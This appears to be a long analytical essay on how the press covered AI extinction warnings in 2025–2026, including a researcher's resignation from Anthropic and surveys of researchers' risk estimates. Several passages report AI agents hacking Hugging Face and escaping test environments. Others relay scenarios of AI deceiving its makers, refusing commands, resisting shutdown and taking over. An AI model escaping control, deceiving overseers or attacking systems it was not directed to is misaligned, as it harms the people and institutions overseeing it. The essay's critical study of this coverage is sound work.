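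The first big revival came in April 2025 with "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. "AI 2027" describes the next few years month by month. AI systems take over the work of AI research, improve rapidly and begin to deceive their makers. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company building the AI slows down and people keep control. In the other, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The scenario gave reporters characters, dates and a plot, along with an account of how extinction might happen, which the one-sentence statement had lacked.

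Kevin Roose, who had covered the 2023 statement, wrote about the *AI 2027* scenario for the *New York Times* under the mild headline "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". He included an objection from Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who did not think the forecast was based on scientific evidence. The scenario's title caused more confusion than any headline. It refers to the year AI overtakes human researchers in the story, not the year of the extinction, and some of the authors thought AI would probably overtake researchers later than that.

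Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. The title could have served as a headline, though it kept the condition that the 2023 headline had dropped. Four days before publication, the *New York Times* ran a profile of Yudkowsky, also by Roose, called "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". Calling him a prophet encouraged readers to judge his temperament instead of his argument. But a major newspaper was now giving a long article to someone whose views the White House press corps had laughed at two and a half years earlier. The book became a bestseller, though reviewers disagreed sharply about whether it deserved to.

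On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a 30-word statement to the press, though its website dates the text 22 September. The statement was nearly as short as the extinction statement, but like the institute's earlier pause letter, it demanded a halt to some AI development. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

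Hinton and Bengio signed again, but many headlines featured Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and reports noted that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, had also signed. The breadth of the coalition was news in itself. The heads of AI companies, whose signatures had been the surprise in 2023, did not sign this time.

The argument over the word "ban" also returned. Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement to show first that the technology was safe. Dean Ball, who had recently advised the Trump White House on AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy and compared it to the round of signatures in 2023.

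The superintelligence statement now has 134,015 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's website, more than four times as many as the pause letter. This suggests that such warnings have a much larger audience than they did in 2023, but it is poor evidence of how much attention the statement received in October 2025. Anyone can sign online, the institute may have promoted the two documents differently, and the total has kept growing, so it may include people who first heard of the statement in September 2026.

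## The warnings of September 2026 and how the press handled them

The warnings that filled the news in September 2026 came from employees of AI companies, many of whom posted them on X within a day of one another. Reporters relayed the warnings quickly and mostly accurately. They did much less to find out what the claims were based on, and several of the main early stories quoted no researcher who disagreed.

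The industry was already uneasy. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and systems at Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of their test environments, according to *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (*The Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2026). On Sunday 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He called a race towards it risky and favoured slowing down, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (*Fortune*, 2026).

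### From a resignation to the evening news

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic only a few months earlier. That day he gave an exclusive interview to Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, so a national newspaper was working on the story before it went viral. Ramkumar described the interview the next evening in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

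Coxon began posting on X shortly after 8 p.m. in New York. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He believed that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful. The sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade came in a later post.

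Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it pursue the goals its makers intend.

Hubinger's reply changed the story by giving reporters a senior scientist who still worked at Anthropic and agreed with Coxon. Ramkumar told PBS that he could have imagined Coxon's colleagues distancing themselves from him, which would have left reporters with one unhappy former employee. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by The Next Web about six hours after the reply, already included Hubinger's agreement in its summary.

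Others joined in overnight and through Wednesday. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described the pace of development as "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction.

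On Wednesday 9 September the conservative Daily Wire, the left-wing British site Novara Media and the London business paper City AM all covered the story. In a statement to City AM, Britain's Cabinet Office said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". That evening Coxon was on CNN with Anderson Cooper, and Geoffrey Hinton was on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Ramkumar, the newspaper reporter who had interviewed Coxon the day before, explained the warning on PBS.

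By Thursday, two days after the first post, politicians were responding. Lichtenberg reported that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg also includes Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development in this response. But The Philadelphia Inquirer had already described a Sanders bill against superintelligent AI as a recent proposal on the 9th, so Coxon cannot have prompted that bill.

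### A hundred million views

News stories used the view count as proof that the warning mattered, and the count rose throughout the week. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* gave 86 million views for Wednesday morning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview with Coxon that day, gave 115 million. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) put the count above 150 million by Thursday afternoon.

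X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so one person can account for several views. But in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press reported that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The story went to news organisations that subscribe to the agency, so the mistake could spread widely. Lichtenberg similarly wrote of more than 100 million "accounts".

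The largest totals also appear to belong to the first post in the series, which announced the resignation and did not mention extinction. The post about AI killing everyone, which contained the sentence that made the headlines, had 24.1 million views in the copy Zeteo reproduced, perhaps a quarter of the number reporters gave. Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million. These are still huge audiences for a warning about AI. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February had drawn about 1 million views.

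### What happened to the wording

Coxon had written about what people in the industry believe could happen "by the end of the decade", about four years away. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quoted him correctly in the article, but the headline put a longer deadline in quotation marks. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, also attributed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to Coxon, and the headline wrongly called him a safety researcher. That error matters because readers would reasonably expect a safety researcher to have studied the danger professionally.

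The 10 per cent estimate was Hubinger's, but on PBS the presenter Geoff Bennett attributed it to Coxon. Ramkumar correctly attributed it to one of Anthropic's top scientists, but made it sound like the company's estimate by paraphrasing him as saying "we think". Hubinger had written "I personally think".

Some headlines suggested more agreement than there was in the posts. Zeteo promised nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", but one of them, Wolfe, had declined to estimate the chance of extinction. On Thursday, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported a statement by Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano had written that people would probably lose control of a poorly aligned superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die" if they did,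 which is short of the extinction in the headline.

Some changes made the story less frightening. A deadline of ten years is less alarming than one of four. Huamani's wire story was also milder than the original, saying only that "some" people working on AI thought it could "threaten human life". The errors look more like the result of haste than of a shared wish to alarm readers.

### What six reports explained

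To judge the story, readers that week needed to know at least where the 10 per cent figure came from, whether other researchers disagreed, and how AI could kill everyone. The table compares six prominent reports from the first day or so, which were not chosen at random.

| Report | Basis for the probability | Disagreement | How extinction would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, Associated Press | Gives no probability | None | Not explained |
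| The Philadelphia Inquirer | None | Officials and executives who favour faster development | Loss of control, without further steps |
| Nolan, *Fortune* | Compares it with a 2022 survey of researchers | None | Not explained, though it describes the recent hacks |
| Axios, on the Anthropic insiders | None | Unnamed critics of the companies' motives | AI improves itself and becomes harder to control |
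| Axios, on p(doom) | Says it can express great uncertainty | Unnamed people who saw Hubinger's post as marketing | Lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that resists shutdown |
| PBS News Hour | None | David Sacks, a presidential adviser, on motives | AI improves itself, rejects commands and uses drones or robots |

None of the six explained how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Nolan came closest to giving readers a comparison, but the survey answers covered extinction "or similarly severe outcomes", while Hubinger's estimate was only about extinction. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", but he has called such numbers wild guesses, so his approval adds little to the evidence.

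The reports differed most on how AI might kill everyone. Bennett asked Ramkumar whether people were picturing a chatbot that wanted to kill everybody, or a chain of events involving a much more capable system. Ramkumar described a chain in which a model learns to train itself, then to refuse human commands, and finally decides that it can pursue its objectives without humans. He stressed that people who fear this outcome don't necessarily think it likely. His explanation took under a minute and left out most of the difficult steps, such as how the system would get control of the drones, but it was specific enough for viewers to question.

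NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted Hubinger's further comment that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. None of the six reports included this qualification, though Axios told readers that nobody was describing an imminent threat, and Bennett's question made a similar point. Someone who read only the wire story could easily have concluded that Coxon was afraid of the chatbots already on sale.

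The lack of dissenting researchers is harder to excuse. When Stephen Hawking gave his warning in 2014, the BBC included another view from a chatbot designer. In September 2026 the six reports mentioned people who doubted the companies' motives or wanted faster development. But an investor who thinks Anthropic wants favourable regulation isn't addressing how likely the danger is. The reports mentioned no computer scientists who think the danger is remote, so readers might have assumed that the only remaining argument was about the companies' sincerity.

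Early reports have to be short, and reporters could not have interviewed everyone overnight. Nolan did include some of the technical case, quoting the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, who said his field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Later reporters had fewer excuses. On 19 September, the public radio programme On the Media devoted *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) to what it called a "feverish debate".

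### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the story back into the news with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

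The *New York Times* linked the essay to the resignation in its opening sentence, which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduced. Amodei gave two other reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it could increasingly help build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of them might do. The resignation may have affected when he published, but the essay does not establish that.

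Amodei's most specific fear was also different from Coxon's. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to grow from there. Yet *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), which introduced a full French text for *Le Grand Continent* the same day, presented the essay as a response to "existential risks". After the resignation, many readers would have taken the essay as a warning about extinction whatever Amodei had written. A count of that week's extinction stories would therefore depend on whether it included coverage of the essay.

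He also said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By his account, the case for slowing down had changed since the pause letter. Readers who saw only a headline about another AI leader calling for a slowdown would have missed that change.

### What the critics objected to

Journalists were among the first to complain about the lack of evidence. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, wrote that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign, and had proposed no legislation. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had not blown the whistle, because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public.

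This criticism is stronger against Coxon's claim of irresponsible company behavior than against his claim that a future system will kill everyone. If a company has behaved irresponsibly, there should be decisions and documents to show it, and reporters could have pressed him for them. No screenshot could show what a system nobody has built will do, so reporters needed to ask about the reasoning behind the second claim.

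Philip Ball, a British science writer, argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that journalists hardly tried to question the warnings. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident, and Ball thought the obvious next question was whether that was all he had. To Ball, no one seemed curious about where Hubinger's number came from either. He believes both men were sincere, and his complaint is about the journalists' questions.

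He also objected to reports that the agents had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. In her view the company lacked proper security. A story about a rogue machine can hide this. Still, the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and their developers didn't notice, so poor security explains their escape better than it explains the attack.

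Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, discusses how reporters treated expertise. When Hinton endorsed the 10 per cent estimate on *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best what it will do. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the pause letter, also objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People who train models know things that outsiders don't, including how unreleased systems behave. But they aren't necessarily experts on biological weapons, military security or how governments respond to emergencies, and an estimate of the chance of extinction depends on all of these.

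The harshest attack came from the American technology writer Karl Bode. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of spreading "doomsday gibberish" that drew attention away from pollution, harm to workers and corruption. He noted that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which phrases such as "three years at OpenAI and Anthropic" tended to obscure. He also thought interviewers should have asked about Coxon's politics after Coxon, on Fox News, praised Donald Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that climate warnings were overplayed.

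However, Bode's description of the coverage is unreliable. He wrote that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. None of the six reports in the table made either claim, and Coxon himself said on CNN that current models were not what scared him. Bode's criticism that Coxon offered little evidence is better supported, but it is much the same as Forlini's.

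Similar complaints appeared elsewhere in Europe. In France, Prévost's *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026) called the week a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry. Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), a media column in the *Irish Times*, carried the milder complaint that coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers".

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement that first studied existential risk, wanted reporters to examine their sources' beliefs. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), published on 2 November, lists seven questions that Torres thinks any journalist covering the subject should be able to answer. The first is about "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that people who held these views founded the leading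 AI companies to create a "posthuman" civilisation that would spread through space, and that reporters who interview them seldom know this.

Unlike Bode and Ball, Torres does not regard extinction as a fantasy. Torres thinks even a superintelligence that did exactly what these founders wanted would probably end the human species by replacing it. Torres therefore calls for more coverage of extinction, from a different angle. Knowing what a source hopes for can help a reader decide how far to trust an estimate, but it cannot show that the estimate is wrong. The label also covers people who disagree strongly about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

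### Whether an unproven warning is news

The best answer to most of these critics is that a public warning by senior staff about their own product is news whether or not it is correct. Axios made this argument on the day. Its editors told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought people in Congress and federal agencies needed to know that AI's creators believed catastrophe was possible. Forlini, despite her objections, agreed that the public needed to hear from credible people inside the companies.

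The standards of ordinary business reporting support the same conclusion. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at about $2 trillion, and Nolan pointed out that it would have to describe its risks to investors. If an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety announced that the company had no plan for making its next model safe, editors would run the story without waiting for an engineer to confirm the probability of a crash. This defence applies better to Hubinger and Marks than to Coxon, who was fairly junior and had just left.

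But it covers only part of what people read and heard. A reporter can establish by quoting Hubinger that he holds this view and that he says Anthropic has no plan, but the one-in-ten chance of AI killing everyone is a forecast. An editor can justify printing the forecast because of who made it, but should also tell readers how Hubinger reached it and who thinks he is wrong. Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Reporters could have tested this by questioning senior employees at several companies, but the early stories that carried the claim included no such check.

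### "Nothing changed"

According to Bode, the *New York Times* had told listeners that Coxon's act of "rebellion" would "change everything". "Spoiler: nothing changed," he wrote on 24 September. He said that no regulation in the public interest had passed or would pass, and that no company was really slowing down.

Five days later, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not mean that the accord is mainly about extinction. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. "Nothing changed" was therefore out of date within a week, but Bode's narrower prediction about regulation still holds because the accord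 is not a law.

It is much less clear whether the coverage influenced the White House. The case for a link rests on the dates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in the week before Coxon resigned, administration officials had won support from the G20 countries for lighter regulation of AI, and Trump had turned aside questions about safety. Three weeks after the resignation, Trump signed an accord. But Ramkumar said on 9 September that the administration was already becoming more willing to examine models before their release, at least on a voluntary basis. The hacking incidents, the employees' letter of July and an election campaign in which AI was a central issue all gave the White House reasons to act, and any of them could have mattered more than a week of coverage.

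## Surveys of AI researchers and the headlines made from them

Hubinger's estimate was one scientist's opinion. Journalists and campaigners also say that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. That figure seems to represent the whole field, but it comes from survey questions that only a few hundred people answered, and those questions also covered outcomes other than extinction.

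### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Its results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), reports 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent. Of the 559 people who answered, 48 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, and a quarter gave it zero.

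Smaller, randomly chosen groups answered more direct questions. One group of 149 people estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was also 5 per cent. Another group of 162 estimated the probability of the same outcomes resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 per cent.

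That last result is probably the source of the claim that Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made in a popular talk. His website said that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent or greater chance of extinction from an "inability to control AI". Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of them "give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction", a claim that could equally come from the 48 per cent figure. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a correction from May 2023, quotes both men.

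"Half of AI researchers" therefore meant either about half of 162 people or about 268 of 559. An accurate version, less catchy but still striking, would be that about half of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

### The larger survey, and what the wording changed

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, inviting about 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals, of whom 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. It added a third form of the direct question, limited to the next 100 years. The press reported the results from a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025.

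| What the question asked about | Year | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, one of five outcomes | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| The same | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | not given |
| The same | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcomes, from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | not given |
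| The same | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control produced a higher median than the general one in both years. It should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due to chance, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one.

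The 2023 figures suggest that the doubled median overstates the difference between the two wordings. With one wording, 47 per cent of people answered 10 per cent or more; with the other, 51 per cent did, a difference small enough to be chance. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10, and the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half of people answer 10 or more.

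The format of the question made a bigger difference. When researchers had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, 38 per cent of them gave the worst one at least 10 per cent, perhaps because the format made them consider the other four. On that question, concern also fell between the two surveys, while extinction warnings were reaching the front pages. The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least 10 per cent dropped from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean probability fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The wider pool of researchers is unlikely to explain this, since people from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else.

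Other questions were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by about 2047, but the automation of every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. In an experiment by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events and were asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

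### One set of answers, three headlines

A small invented survey shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 15, 50, 80

The median is the sixth answer, 5 per cent. The mean is the total, 176, divided by 11, which is 16 per cent. Five of the eleven answers are 10 or higher, or 45 per cent. An editor could choose any of three headlines:

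- "Typical AI researcher puts risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent"
- "AI researchers see one-in-six chance of catastrophe, on average"
- "Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe"

All three headlines are accurate, and so is the much calmer "Most AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or less". If the most worried respondent changed their answer from 80 to 20 per cent, the mean would drop to about 10.5 per cent, but the other two figures would stay the same. If the middle respondent instead changed theirs from 5 to 10 per cent, the median would double and "nearly half" would become "most".

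The real answers from 2023 were similarly skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very large numbers. A reporter who writes only that researchers "put the risk at" some figure leaves out whether it is the mean or the median, which readers need to know to interpret it.

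### Who answered and who didn't

The 2023 correction objected that only 4 per cent of the people invited had answered the question. The figure is correct, since 162 is about 4 per cent of 4,271, but it is misleading because the survey software had randomly given the other respondents different questions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. A random group of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the much larger group that answered the same question in 2023 gave the same median.

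The more serious problem is that 83 to 85 per cent of the researchers never replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would make the field look more worried than it is. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the 2023 question, the median was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure.

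AI Impacts did much more than the organisers of a public event to avoid this. It wrote to researchers individually, paid them to take part, and described the 2023 survey only as about "the future of AI progress". The 2022 questionnaire also opened without mentioning extinction. About 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up.

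Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, also checked for bias among those who replied. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had no obvious reason to join a survey about them, yet their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. She also found that women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply too, but gave higher risks, so the two biases partly cancel out.

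This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not create the 5 per cent median. It is weaker support for the line about half of researchers, because the median barely changes when the share of researchers answering 10 per cent or more changes. On the question with five outcomes, that share fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while the median stayed at 5 per cent.

Grace's check also can't include people who refused to take part, such as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. He objected to what he saw as an "AI-doomer" framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If 47 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have, the true share for everyone invited in 2023 would be about a third. Grace's checks don't suggest a gap that large, but they don't rule it out.

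Critics also questioned the survey's funding, some of which came from organisations concerned about existential risk. Grace replied that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to pay for that if the aim were a biased result. A better safeguard is that the questions and anonymised data are published, so other researchers can check her work.

### Numbers without a model

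Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would measure only what they think. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many such guesses produces only another guess. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI risk have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than other people's.

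Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that because their answers disagree, many must be far from the truth. Grace still defends the survey because it shows that people were wrong to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk. Grace also argues that governments have to decide whether to speed up or restrain a technology before anyone has a reliable model of it, so they are relying on somebody's guess in any case.

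Her defence works for a headline about researchers' opinions, but not for one that presents their answers as the measured chance of a disaster. Gizmodo at least attributed the numbers to researchers in its report on the 2023 survey, but a chart caption mentioned "human extinction" and left out disempowerment.

Grace herself lists that shortening among the survey's main limitations. The answers don't show how much of each person's probability was for literal extinction, and she thinks some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when given the option. A researcher who feared a permanent dictatorship run with AI could have answered 10 per cent while believing almost nobody would die.

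The headlines also left out a question about other people's fears, from the same survey as the alarming statistic. In 2023, 55 per cent of the 671 researchers who answered it said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) objected in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024 the team instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of the answers were about existential risk. Another 4 per cent were about alignment and control, while 11 per cent were about malicious use, 10 per cent about misuse and 9 per cent about misinformation.

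Karanam, a member of the team, wrote about the result under the headline *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. This overstates the result in the other direction, because a researcher could put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The AI Impacts results fit this explanation, since 86 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

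The UCL survey was larger, with 4,260 responses analysed, but it probably has a bigger problem with non-response. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who began the survey. The responses they analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people they emailed. They also did not pay participants.

Their other results show that researchers are hopeful about AI but have concerns. Only 9 per cent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in an official survey. But four in ten said companies should not develop AI as fast as possible, according to Tech Brew (2025), while 29 per cent said they should.

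### Where opinion stands now

Researchers seem to have become more willing to slow AI development. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

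Researchers' current estimates of the probability of extinction are harder to establish. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote the FAQ, after the 2023 paper had come out in a journal. The familiar figures still quoted in late 2026 therefore come from answers given in 2022 or 2023, long before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Those 2023 answers are still the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The models' 10 per cent falls between the researchers' median and mean. This figure is hardly independent of human opinion, because language models learn from human writing, including much press coverage of p(doom).

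### Why researchers disagree

Disagreement about the risk partly reflects different ideas of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, and that people could simply turn off a badly behaved one. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and resist control.

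Academics and safety researchers disagreed especially sharply about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. The two groups disagreed less about whether catastrophic risks deserve attention than about how likely a catastrophe was, and 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

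Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying running and acquiring resources. Field concluded that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts.

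But the cause could run the other way, since someone who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The sample is also weak. One in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship programme.

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are much less worried than AI researchers. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3 per cent, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75 per cent. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2100.

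### Survey medians and famous names

A survey median and a named person's p(doom) are different kinds of evidence. The median is the middle answer from a group of people mostly unknown to readers, while a named estimate usually comes from someone reporters already consult because of their views on the subject.

Lists of estimates from named people make the field look much more worried than surveys do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's estimates, the lowest being Yann LeCun's at under 0.01 per cent. If we use the midpoint of each range, such as 15 per cent for Hinton's 10 to 20, the median of the list is 20 per cent, four times the usual survey median of 5 per cent. Ten of the eleven estimates are 10 per cent or higher, while fewer than half the researchers gave a figure that high on the direct question with the most responses in the 2023 survey.

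The press cited the survey figure most often in the months after ChatGPT's release. By May 2023 AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of its 2022 results, five of them in the *New York Times*. Several were in opinion columns and interviews, where writers used the results as evidence that worry about AI was widespread.

In September 2026, news stories mostly cited named people rather than surveys. Axios built its guide to p(doom) around individual estimates, and of the six early reports compared above, only Nolan's cited a survey of researchers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". This pattern is an impression from prominent examples, as no one has counted such choices across the whole press.

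A headline can make a personal estimate look like a measurement by putting the number before its source. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* opened with the probability and attributed it to an Anthropic researcher only at the end. Readers would have known from the start whose number it was if the headline had begun with "One Anthropic researcher thinks".

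## Why extinction warnings get coverage

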